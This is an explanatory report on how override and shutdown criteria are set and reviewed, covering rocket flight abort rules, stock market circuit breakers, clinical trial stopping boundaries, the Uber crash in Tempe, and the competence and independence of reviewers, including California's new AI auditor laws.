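A rocket's flight safety system can end the flight by shutting down the engines or setting off explosives. Under section 450.108 of the American launch regulations, the system must act when valid data show that the rocket has crossed a flight safety limit. Many of these limits are lines on a map. The system compares them with the rocket's impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment.

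The launch company sets the limits and must explain each one to the FAA, including the exact numbers that trigger an abort. It can follow the method in the FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) or propose another. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021), in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*, told companies that the FAA must approve any departure from what that guidance says they "should" do. The older regulations set detailed requirements for abort rules in several sections. The current regulations, Part 450, mostly state what the rules must achieve. They have governed all launch and re-entry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

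Whether a rocket needs a flight safety system depends on how much harm a failure would do. Engineers assume a particular failure has happened and estimate the average number of casualties it would cause among people outside the areas the company controls. If this average is above 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such failures, the company must fit a system that meets the strictest reliability standard. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies, and below 0.001 the company may fly without a flight safety system.

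The calculation assumes that the failure happens, so a company cannot lower the result by arguing that the failure is unlikely. Boeing's analysts did something close to that when they multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by one in a thousand. There is an exception if the FAA agrees that a rocket has demonstrated enough reliability.

The hardest part of the criterion is what to do when the tracking data stop. The rocket may be flying normally with a broken transmitter, or it may be heading for a town. The FAA's guidance recommends starting a countdown when the data are lost and ending the flight when it reaches zero. If a rocket that went wrong just after its last good reading could reach a limit in 12 seconds, and an abort takes 2 seconds, the countdown can last at most 10 seconds. But if the rocket is passing over a populated area when the data stop, the guidance recommends waiting until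 a normal flight would have cleared the area, because the wreckage could fall on people below.

Rocket Lab lost its first Electron rocket to a rule of this kind in May 2017. About four minutes after the launch from New Zealand, safety officials lost the rocket's signal and ended the flight, as their procedures required. The rocket was on course, and Rocket Lab's own equipment was still receiving good data. The officials had lost the signal because a contractor had misconfigured a piece of ground equipment. The override was needless, but the officials were right to follow the rule given the information they had. A reviewer could have done more good by checking whether the tracking equipment shared a single weak point than by arguing about the length of the rule's countdown.

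At the government launch ranges in Florida and California, the safety officer who could destroy a rocket traditionally worked for the military, not the launch company. The officer watched the tracking displays and sent the command, and had no stake in the satellite on board. This was a strong form of independence because an outsider both reviewed the rule and made the decision.

According to the FAA, when a person is part of the response to a rocket failure, that person's delay is usually the longest and one of the most uncertain. Its guidance says companies should estimate this delay from studies of how officers respond to simulated failures, with noisy data and different kinds of fault. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds would not have met that standard. The guidance also advises against relying on an officer to judge whether a rocket is flying erratically,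 and calls numerical rules "a far more reliable solution".

On many rocket launches, an onboard computer now decides whether to terminate the flight. SpaceX first relied on one for a launch from Florida in February 2017. The computer removes the human delay and can keep working when the link to the ground fails. But it also replaces the independent officer, so any independent judgement has to be built into the rules and software before launch.

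Government engineers developed core software that companies can load with the rules for each mission, so reviewers don't have to start from new code every time. For systems that need the highest reliability, the FAA accepts a standard from the Range Commanders Council, a body of government test ranges. A company that wants to adapt the standard must get the FAA to accept its version before applying for a licence. The company must also include the chance of system failure in its risk calculation. Even for a system that meets the highest standard, the guidance allows a reliability of 99.9%, so the calculation must assume that the system fails to carry out one needed abort in a thousand.

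A reviewer can test a computer's rules on thousands of simulated flights, which would be impossible with an officer. The simulations don't test whether the explosives can break up the rocket. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the rocket began to tumble and its computer triggered the destruct charges. The charges fired, but the rocket held together for about 40 seconds more. SpaceX led the investigation under FAA supervision, and the FAA closed it that September with a list of 63 corrective actions. The threshold and the software had worked, but the destruct action was too weak, as was the relief system at Louisville.

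### Halting the stock market

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The two 15-minute pauses do not apply after 3:25 in the afternoon. The aim is to give people time to check the news and find buyers before falling prices prompt more selling.

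The percentage fall is a stand-in for panic, which nobody can measure directly. A 7% fall may be a sensible response to terrible news, in which case the halt only delays a price the market will reach anyway. Nobody can establish by experiment how large a fall is unsafe, as a plant engineer can with the pressure in a vessel.

The exchanges write the rule and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which invites public comment and decides whether to approve it. The first version followed the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost nearly 23% in a day. By 2010 the lowest threshold for a halt was a 10% fall in the Dow. On 6 May that year the index fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, without triggering a halt. An advisory committee that included academics and former regulators then suggested several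 changes, including a switch to the broader S&P 500. The SEC approved the present thresholds in 2012.

The market reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the coronavirus spread. It never reached 13%, though it closed down 12% on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms studied the four halts and reported in 2021 that they had calmed the market without causing harm, and that the thresholds should not change. The SEC made the rule permanent the following year.

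The working group's verdict is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exchanges were judging their own rule and nobody can know how prices would have moved on those four days without a halt. But the permanent rule requires testing and review, which most of the criteria in aviation and nuclear power do not. The exchanges must test the halt every year and send the SEC an analysis within six months of each real halt. After a fall of more than 5%, they must also consider whether the rule needs changing, even if trading never stopped. A similar duty would have required someone to review the near misses around Reagan airport.

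China tried a similar rule in January 2016. After a public consultation and with their regulator's approval, its exchanges set a 15-minute halt for a 5% move in the CSI 300 index and a halt for the rest of the day for a 7% move. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, trading paused, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened, and only about two minutes after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

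Many people, including the regulator, suspected that the threshold had helped to cause the falls. A shareholder who expects the market to close at 7% has a reason to sell at 5%, because there may be no chance to sell later. When enough people do this, they push the price to the threshold. Economists call this a magnet effect. It doesn't occur in the pressure vessel, because the gas behaves the same way whether the trip is set at 48 bar or 52.

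The case against the Chinese rule is good but not conclusive. The currency was weakening that week, and investors feared that a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also fell by about 6% on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. But the speed of the final fall on 7 January is hard to explain by economic news that investors had already read.

The design also made a magnet effect more likely. China left 2 percentage points between its thresholds, where the United States leaves 6, and the Chinese index had fallen by more than 7% on several days the previous summer. From those figures, a reviewer could have predicted frequent halts, but to foresee the rush between the two thresholds, she would also have had to ask how people would behave once they knew where the thresholds were. That question matters for any criterion that the people subject to it can anticipate.

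### Stopping a clinical trial

Clinical trials are a useful precedent for giving an outside committee both the evidence and an agreed rule for judging it, although a trial is not an automated system and stopping one does not transfer control between a person and a machine.

In a large trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is receiving the new drug and who is receiving a placebo. A data monitoring committee, typically made up of doctors and at least one statistician who have no other part in the trial, sees the results as they accumulate. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor, often a drug company, decides. American regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but sponsors commonly set one up when patients may die.

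The trial's designers write down in advance how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping, and the committee normally reviews this boundary before it sees any results. The boundary must be stricter than the usual 5% significance level because the committee looks at the data several times. A drug that does nothing will appear to have an effect in one trial out of twenty if the committee looks once at the 5% level, and more often if it looks five times and may stop the trial at any of them.

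Checking a single trial's results five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of at least one false result, nearly three times the intended rate. Five separate trials would give a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23). The figure is lower for a single trial because each check includes all the earlier patients, so the results overlap. A widely used remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, sets a very strict threshold for early checks and loosens it as the data build up.

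| Look at the data | Chance of a false stop so far, using 5% each time | Level required by the O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 0.0005% |
| Second | 8% | 0.1% |
| Third | 11% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 13% | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 14% | 4.1% |

The levels in the last column keep the total chance of a false stop over all five looks at 5%. Repeated checks also raise the total chance of a false alarm for any other threshold. If an operator quotes a tiny false-alarm rate per check, a reviewer should ask how many checks the system makes in a year and how much each one overlaps with the one before.

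A false stop does harm in a trial too. If the committee halts a trial because a useless drug appears to work, doctors may adopt it, and nobody may be willing to run the trial again. Even when the drug does work, trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the results.

Missed stops can be worse, as a heart trial in the United States showed in 1989. Doctors were giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing they would prevent sudden death. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs early. By then 56 of the 730 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The patients' own doctors would have had difficulty noticing the extra deaths, because they did not know who was taking what and expected the drugs to help.

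The committee's knowledge also lets it contradict the sponsor. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. A federal health institute had convened the trial's monitoring committee, which wrote to the institute and the company that the announcement might rest on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day, and the company's fuller analysis later that week put the figure at 76%. The difference was small, but an ordinary outsider could not have spotted it.

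Committees may continue a trial past its stopping boundary if the patients are doing well on other measures, or stop before reaching it if an unexpected side effect appears. Committee review would be too slow for a reactor trip, which has seconds to act. A committee could more plausibly oversee decisions that take days, such as whether to lower a threshold after a run of needless overrides.

### The crash in Tempe

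On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel as the human controller, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then did not brake for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked whether the danger was real. If the car could then still avoid the collision within the same braking limits, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

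The NTSB, which investigated, reconstructed what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, the alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
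| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle the emergency, but the alarm came only a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react, so a driver could have prevented the crash, but only by watching the road continuously.

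People are bad at that kind of watching, and they get worse as the automation improves, because they rarely see it fail. This driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. A camera in the car recorded her, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car.

Uber's limits on braking may have mattered more than the one-second hold, which has attracted a lot of the blame. Going by the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the hold began. If it had started braking then, but built up the force as gradually as Uber's limits required, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the start would have cut that to about 17 mph. These figures are rough, but a reviewer who got Uber to remove only the hold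 would have achieved little.

Uber made all of these choices because it feared needless braking. That fear had some basis. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of those followed unnecessary braking. The NTSB accepted that a short hold might be reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with not braking merely to lessen an impact, when the only other protection was one person.

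The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber first said it did this to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Uber and Volvo later told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed track also found that the system either avoided a dummy or slowed the car considerably.

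When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also phased out the hold and let the car brake to soften a collision. Uber fixed the radar problem within nine months, and an outside reviewer might have asked for the fix earlier.

No such reviewer existed. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, did not test or certify self-driving cars before companies put them on the road. Arizona did not ask Uber to apply for permission. Seventeen days before the crash, the state's governor ordered companies to submit a written statement about their safety, but only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber had a safety driver in the car, so it did not have to submit one.

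Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know how an accident ended overestimate what others could have foreseen. The warning is generally fair, but Uber had foreseen this hazard. It trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software had no provision for them. Comparing the training manual with the software's design would have exposed the gap without hindsight.

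The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Self-certification and type approval

The gap in Tempe reflects how the United States regulates all cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, as they do for automatic braking, and NHTSA steps in only afterwards, through tests and recalls. This lets companies introduce new technology quickly, and it works reasonably well when a standard has clear tests. But at the start of 2026 there was still no federal standard for how well an automated driving system must drive, so manufacturers had nothing to certify that performance against.

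After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA had left submission voluntary. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes, under an order it relaxed in 2025, but companies file those reports only after the harm has occurred.

Some states go further. California requires a permit to test or operate driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the kind of collision and pulled the car over, as it would after a minor one, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe response, but the software used it in the wrong situation. California's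 regulators said that Cruise did not at first show them the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The state could stop the cars by suspending the permits, but it still depended on Cruise for information about why it should.

In Europe, a government authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In Britain, that authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that such an authority may appoint technical services to carry out tests and inspections on its behalf. This system looks much more like outside review than the American arrangement, and it has produced detailed criteria for transferring control between car and driver.

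UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must clearly warn the driver when it needs them to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself, but it generally has to wait at least ten seconds first. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer to avoid it or reduce its severity. Uber's criterion would have failed the warning and collision requirements, since it provided for no warning at the start of the emergency and no hard braking to lessen an impact.

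The European Union added rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 that require the approving authority to examine how the manufacturer manages safety, as well as test the vehicle. UN regulators have since drawn up broader rules for automated driving, with parallel versions for countries that approve vehicles in advance and those that let manufacturers certify their own. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

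Approval in advance has its own weaknesses. A manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, and the other countries generally have to accept the result, so an authority that wants the business has a reason to be lenient. Passing an official test may also prove little. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised when they were undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Both European and American authorities had approved those cars before sale. Researchers from West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust emissions on ordinary roads.

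## Who is qualified to review override criteria?

An override criterion draws on several fields, and someone who can find a mistake in one part often has no training in the others, so it makes more sense to ask whether a team is qualified than whether a person is. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, for example, knew how to measure the exhaust of a moving car. That skill would have been little use at Louisville, where the missing knowledge was how sugar behaves when it overheats.

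### What a review team has to know

Accidents with overrides point to seven kinds of knowledge, each of which catches a different error.

| Knowledge | What the reviewer asks | An error it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | How fast can things go wrong, and does the action stop them? | The relief system at Louisville was far too small for the breakdown of sugar |
| Control engineering and software | What happens if an input is false? | MCAS acted on a single sensor |
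| Human factors | How long do ordinary people take to respond? | Boeing assumed that pilots would need four seconds |
| Daily operation | What do staff really do with the system? | Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the videos of their safety drivers |
| Statistics of rare events | Do the data support the claimed failure rate? | Boeing's analysts multiplied a failure rate by one in a thousand without good reason |
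| Security | Could someone set off or block the override on purpose? | Attackers reached the shutdown controllers of a Saudi plant |
| Law | Who has authority, and whose order wins? | The rules on TCAS before Überlingen partly contradicted each other |

In the 2017 Saudi attack, the attackers used malware called Triton to get into the controllers that would shut down a petrochemical plant in an emergency. Each controller had three processors that voted, which guards against a faulty processor but not against someone who reprograms all three. The malware shut the plant down needlessly, apparently by mistake, and investigators then found it. The attackers could also have used their access to block a necessary shutdown. The controllers had a key switch that could prevent remote changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. A security specialist would know why the key mattered,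 but someone who had worked at the plant would be more likely to know that staff left it in that position.

Some of the worst errors are easy to miss from within a single profession. Dropping the g-force condition from MCAS made sense aerodynamically, but a control engineer could have pointed out that the condition also protected against a faulty sensor. A human-factors specialist could have doubted that pilots would react in time when the sensor failed. Each of them might have approved the part they understood, so they also needed to discuss the change together.

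A reviewer's job title can also conceal a lack of relevant expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), the international team that examined the 737 MAX, noted that test pilots who work on certification may not know enough about airline operations, while pilots who evaluate operations may not know enough about certification. A panel that includes a pilot may still have nobody who knows how a tired airline crew responds to several alarms at once.

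A small plant doesn't need seven reviewers. For the invented vessel, a chemical engineer, a control engineer who is good at statistics and somebody who has run a similar plant could cover most of the list, and they could bring in a security specialist for a day. They should record who covered each field and which fields nobody covered. Having one reviewer skilled in hazard analysis also helps, since the STPA team at the fertiliser plant found a fault that people who knew the plant better had missed.

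The first row is the hardest to fill for AI. A chemist can heat sugar in a laboratory and measure what happens, but nobody has an equally dependable way to find out what a new model might do. The companies that built the newest models also have much of the experience with them.

### Experience, certificates and accreditation

The simplest way to establish competence is to require experience. The American workplace-safety rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals requires the team that analyses the hazards to have expertise in engineering and in running the process. The team must also include at least one employee with experience of that particular process and one member who knows the method of analysis. The process-industry standard for shutdown systems requires an assessment team to include a senior competent person from outside the design team. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing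 company, also certifies individuals in functional safety if they have about three years' experience and pass an examination.

Experience is easy to check, but it mostly teaches people how a system behaves on ordinary days. An engineer with ten years at the Louisville plant would have had ten years of evidence that the sugar was harmless. That experience would have helped a reviewer find a bypassed alarm, but it would probably have made the real danger harder to believe.

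Accreditation applies to an organisation rather than a person. The international standard ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of inspection bodies, as European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* explains. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether an inspection body meets the standard. Under the 2012 edition, the inspection body must give new inspectors an induction and a period of supervised work, then continue to monitor them.

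A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, came out in March 2026, and these bodies have until March 2029 to switch to it. *Transition requirements for inspections bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026*, from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, lists a stronger focus on managing staff competence among the main changes. The standard applies to inspectors of boilers and lifts and also, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), to the outside assessors in an American cybersecurity certification scheme. Accreditors could in principle use it for reviewers of AI shutdown rules too.

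Inspection normally compares something with requirements that somebody else has defined. An accredited body may therefore be competent to confirm that the vessel trips at 48 bar but employ nobody who can judge whether 48 bar is right. The standard does let inspectors use professional judgement against general requirements, such as that the trip act before the vessel reaches its limit. The client has to read the scope of a body's accreditation to see whether it can do this.

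### The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX

A government can appoint a panel of experts to review a question that comes up once and spans many fields. The FAA did this in 2019 when it set up the JATR, which had a chairman and 28 other members. CAPA (2019), an aviation news service, named most of the authorities that took part.

| Members | What they could bring |
|---|---|
| FAA staff who had no part in certifying the MAX | Knowledge of the American rules and how the agency applies them |
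| NASA | Research expertise from outside the certification system |
| The authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Experience of licensing and training pilots and, in most cases, of certifying aircraft or parts |
| Christopher Hart, chairman | 12 years at the NTSB, which he had led, and 14 at the FAA |

Hart is also a pilot with degrees in aeronautical engineering and law, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. But in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) told senators that he was "not a certification process expert". He thought this was an advantage because he was not attached to the way the FAA had always done things. That is reasonable for a chairman with specialists around him, but a panel without certification experts could not have followed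 Boeing's documents.

The foreign authorities brought knowledge of how pilots interact with automation, as well as extra engineers. Every country that trains pilots has some of this knowledge. Hart contrasted the MAX with two earlier airliners that the FAA had grounded for mechanical faults, where pilot skill was not in question. MCAS usually worked, and when it failed some crews coped, including the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The problem therefore lay partly in how pilots and automation interacted.

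Still, the JATR reported that it lacked the expertise to reach a conclusion on whether the design was suitable for maintenance, although this was part of its task and one of its seven subgroups had maintenance in its title. Later that month, Indonesian investigators reported that a repair shop had miscalibrated the angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. A maintenance specialist on the JATR might not have found that error, but would have been well placed to ask how often such sensors go wrong after a repair. That rate matters a great deal when a system relies on a single sensor.

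Dividing the work also risked repeating a failure the JATR itself had criticized, that nobody had assessed MCAS as a whole. To address this, the team met again late in the summer to consider its draft as one document. The team didn't seek consensus, and its charter encouraged members to make recommendations whether or not the others agreed, so a specialist could raise a point that the rest could not judge.

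After the crashes, Congress set up a broader panel to review delegation. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Membership Roster* (2023) lists 24 people. Five worked for the FAA, two for NASA, four for airlines and four for manufacturers. Six came from unions that represent pilots, engineers, machinists and government aviation staff, two from universities and one from a law firm. Both NASA members specialised in how people work with systems. Five of the company members worked in their own firms' delegation programmes, so they knew first-hand how such programmes operate.

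This panel's voting rules also made room for specialists. The FAA's *Charter of the Organization Designation Authorizations for Transport Airplanes Expert Review Panel* (2022) required the support of 18 members, three-quarters of the panel, for a recommendation but only 10 for a finding, so a well-informed minority could put a fact on record. Dissenters could attach their views.

Expertise often comes with a conflict of interest. The FAA's panel on Boeing's safety culture at first included the head of certification for Airbus in the United States, who presumably knew as much as anyone about certifying large airliners. Insurance Journal's *Airbus Withdraws From U.S. FAA Boeing Safety Culture Panel* (2023) reported that he withdrew within days because the panel was concentrating on one manufacturer. So few companies build such aircraft that it would be hard to find someone with equal knowledge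 and no stake.

### What California requires of AI reviewers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on who may assess AI systems. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The state must have its criteria ready by 1 January 2028 | The register must open by 1 January 2029, and unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct covered audits from that date |
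| Test of competence | The state judges each applicant's qualifications and methods | The auditor must ensure that each team has the necessary skills |
| Duty on AI companies | None to hire a verification organisation | None to undergo an audit |

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) puts the Government Operations Agency, a state department, in charge of the designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. In writing its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency decides how much expertise is sufficient. The law also requires procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including doubts about competence. Each organisation must report every year on its methods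 and any changes to its funding or governance.

Under AB 1405, the state checks much less before an auditor starts work. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor files a description of its services, any certifications it holds, the standards it follows and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. But the law does require a qualified team, whose members must "collectively possess" the knowledge the audit needs, including any specialist expertise.

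Enforcement of that duty depends mainly on complaints. The agency may investigate a report of misconduct, and can strike off an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem. But the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited, so an outside expert who could recognise poor work may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are more likely to notice poor work, and the law protects them if they speak up. For readers of an audit, the most useful provision may be the requirement that the report state its limitations, including anything in its scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in access. The JATR's admission about maintenance is a good example.

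Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead of several of these requirements. They have long experience of checking evidence and documenting conclusions, and their code requires them to be competent for each job. But they can get a licence without understanding how a model behaves, so an accounting firm that reviews a shutdown rule would still have to bring in people with that knowledge.

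AB 1405 covers audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, so it will not apply to every review of an override criterion. A company that asks outsiders to examine a stopping rule that no state law requires would not need a registered auditor.

Little is known about how many people could do this work well. The register may produce the first official count, but not until 2029, and it will count only the businesses that registered. Demand for reviewers may grow sooner. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and regarded the two laws as groundwork for later requirements. Aviation is a much older field, and its regulators already have trouble finding experts. The JATR found that the FAA had very few human-factors experts on its certification staff, and Hart said that regulators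 around the world were finding it harder to hire and keep leading technologists.

At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register of auditors premature because no objective standards existed for judging them, according to an automated summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The final law only partly answers this objection. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few. But standards usually develop from practice, and the state's criteria for verification organisations are due a year before the register opens. If those criteria are specific about competence, auditors could adopt them too.

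### Should affected people have a say?

Some people think a threshold is a technical matter that should be left to experts. On this view, a neighbour of the invented plant cannot know whether the plant should trip at 48 bar, and fear of an explosion might make her demand a setting that is far too low. Others reply that the threshold determines how much danger the neighbour lives with, and that an engineering degree doesn't give anyone the right to decide that for her.

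Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates the size of a risk from whether it is acceptable. Suppose the vessel's cooling fails once in ten years and the trip then fails 0.35% of the time, which is the sum of the earlier figures for its sensors and valves. If the relief valve also fails in one such case in a hundred, and a burst would kill the nearest neighbour one time in ten, that neighbour's chance of being killed by a burst is about 1 in 3 million a year. If the relief valve is too small to cope, as it was at Louisville, the chance is about 1 in 29,000 a year. A laboratory test, unlike a vote of the neighbours, can show which figure is closer to the truth.

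The laboratory cannot say whether 1 in 29,000 is acceptable. In its published guidelines, Britain's HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE first published the guidelines in 1988, after the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that it publish its thinking so that the public could discuss it. It issued a revised version in 1992.

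The separation is imperfect. Estimates contain choices about caution, as in the argument over whether a nuclear setpoint should leave a 2.5% or a 5% chance that a channel trips late. Experts also need information from affected people, such as pilots who know which alarms they ignore and plant workers who know what the night shift bypasses. Affected people should be able to give evidence about the size of a risk, and reviewers should test it like any other evidence.

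Javier de Luis belonged to both groups. He was an aerospace engineer and MIT lecturer on the panel that Congress required after the MAX crashes, and his sister Graziella died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* notes that the panel included him at the urging of Senator Maria Cantwell. De Luis (2024) described his engineering credentials to the committee, then said they were not why he was there. His case shows that a personal stake need not disqualify someone from technical work, and as one of 24 members he could not have decided a finding alone. But his case tells us little about what a bereaved relative without a doctorate in aeronautics could contribute, and most affected people do not have one.

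Deciding who counts as affected can also be hard. Drivers behind an automated truck are at risk if it brakes needlessly, while pedestrians in front of it are at risk if it fails to brake. If a government takes an AI model offline, people who depend on it lose the use of it, while the people it might have harmed may live in another country and never have heard of it. The people who volunteer to speak for either group may not be typical of it.

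It is usually better to set the acceptable level of risk in public rules than to decide it anew in each review. The American limits on expected casualties from a rocket failure are an example. Reviewers of a particular launch can check the company's estimate against these limits without asking coastal residents what risk they would accept. But if the operator has chosen the acceptable level itself, nobody outside has agreed to it, and adding experts to the review does not change that. The review team should then identify the value judgement behind the override trigger and put it to a regulator or legislature that has heard from the people at risk.

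SB 813 gives experts a more secure role than it gives affected people. The agency must convene working groups to help it identify standards and write its criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". This seems fine for deciding how to measure what a model can do, but it is harder to defend if the working groups also end up deciding how much danger is acceptable. The agency can still invite other people to join them, since the law sets only a minimum membership, and it must report their findings to the Legislature.

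## How can a reviewer be kept independent of the operator?

A reviewer who finds that the vessel's shutdown comes 1.8 seconds too late for a double dose has to report this to the company that runs the vessel. Suppose the company is paying her $40,000 and has four more plants to review at the same fee each. If an unwelcome report reduces her chance of getting each job from near certain to even, being candid costs her about $80,000 on average, twice her fee for this review.

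Anyone with a copy of a reviewer's contract can check who hired her and who may fire her, but nobody outside can inspect her motives. It is therefore more useful to treat independence as a set of arrangements than as a character trait, even though a reviewer whom the operator can fire may well be candid.

| Arrangement | How it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer | The operator shops around for a lenient one | A regulator assigns reviewers, preferably by lottery |
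| Who pays her | The fee depends on a welcome result, or is too low to cover real work | A fixed fee from a common fund |
| Who can dismiss her | Someone removes her after a critical finding | A fixed term, with removal only for causes set out in advance |
| Where she worked before and may work next | She judges her own old work, or hopes for a job | Disclosure, and a waiting period in both directions |
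| Who controls the evidence | The operator shows her a selection | A right to see records, run tests and talk to staff in private |
| Who decides on publication | The operator edits the report or buries it | The reviewer decides, apart from a short list of secrets |

A weakness in one arrangement can make the others ineffective. Paying reviewers from a common fund achieves little if the operator still picks the reviewer, because reviewers can still get work by being known as lenient. Even if the state chooses and pays the reviewer, she is not much use if the operator decides which files she sees.

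### Degrees of independence in engineering standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires an assessor to judge whether a safety system performs its function. It sets the assessor's minimum independence according to how severe the consequences of a failure could be.

| Worst likely consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A separate person |
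| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A separate person or department |
| Several deaths | A separate department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

Where the standard offers two levels, the stricter one is more appropriate if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. A second scale covers the design phases and is based on how reliable the safety function has to be.

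A separate person must have no direct responsibility for the work she assesses, but she may work beside the people who do it. A separate organisation must have its own management and resources. The vessel could kill several people if it burst, so the assessor would have to come from at least another department, and from another organisation if the chemistry was unfamiliar.

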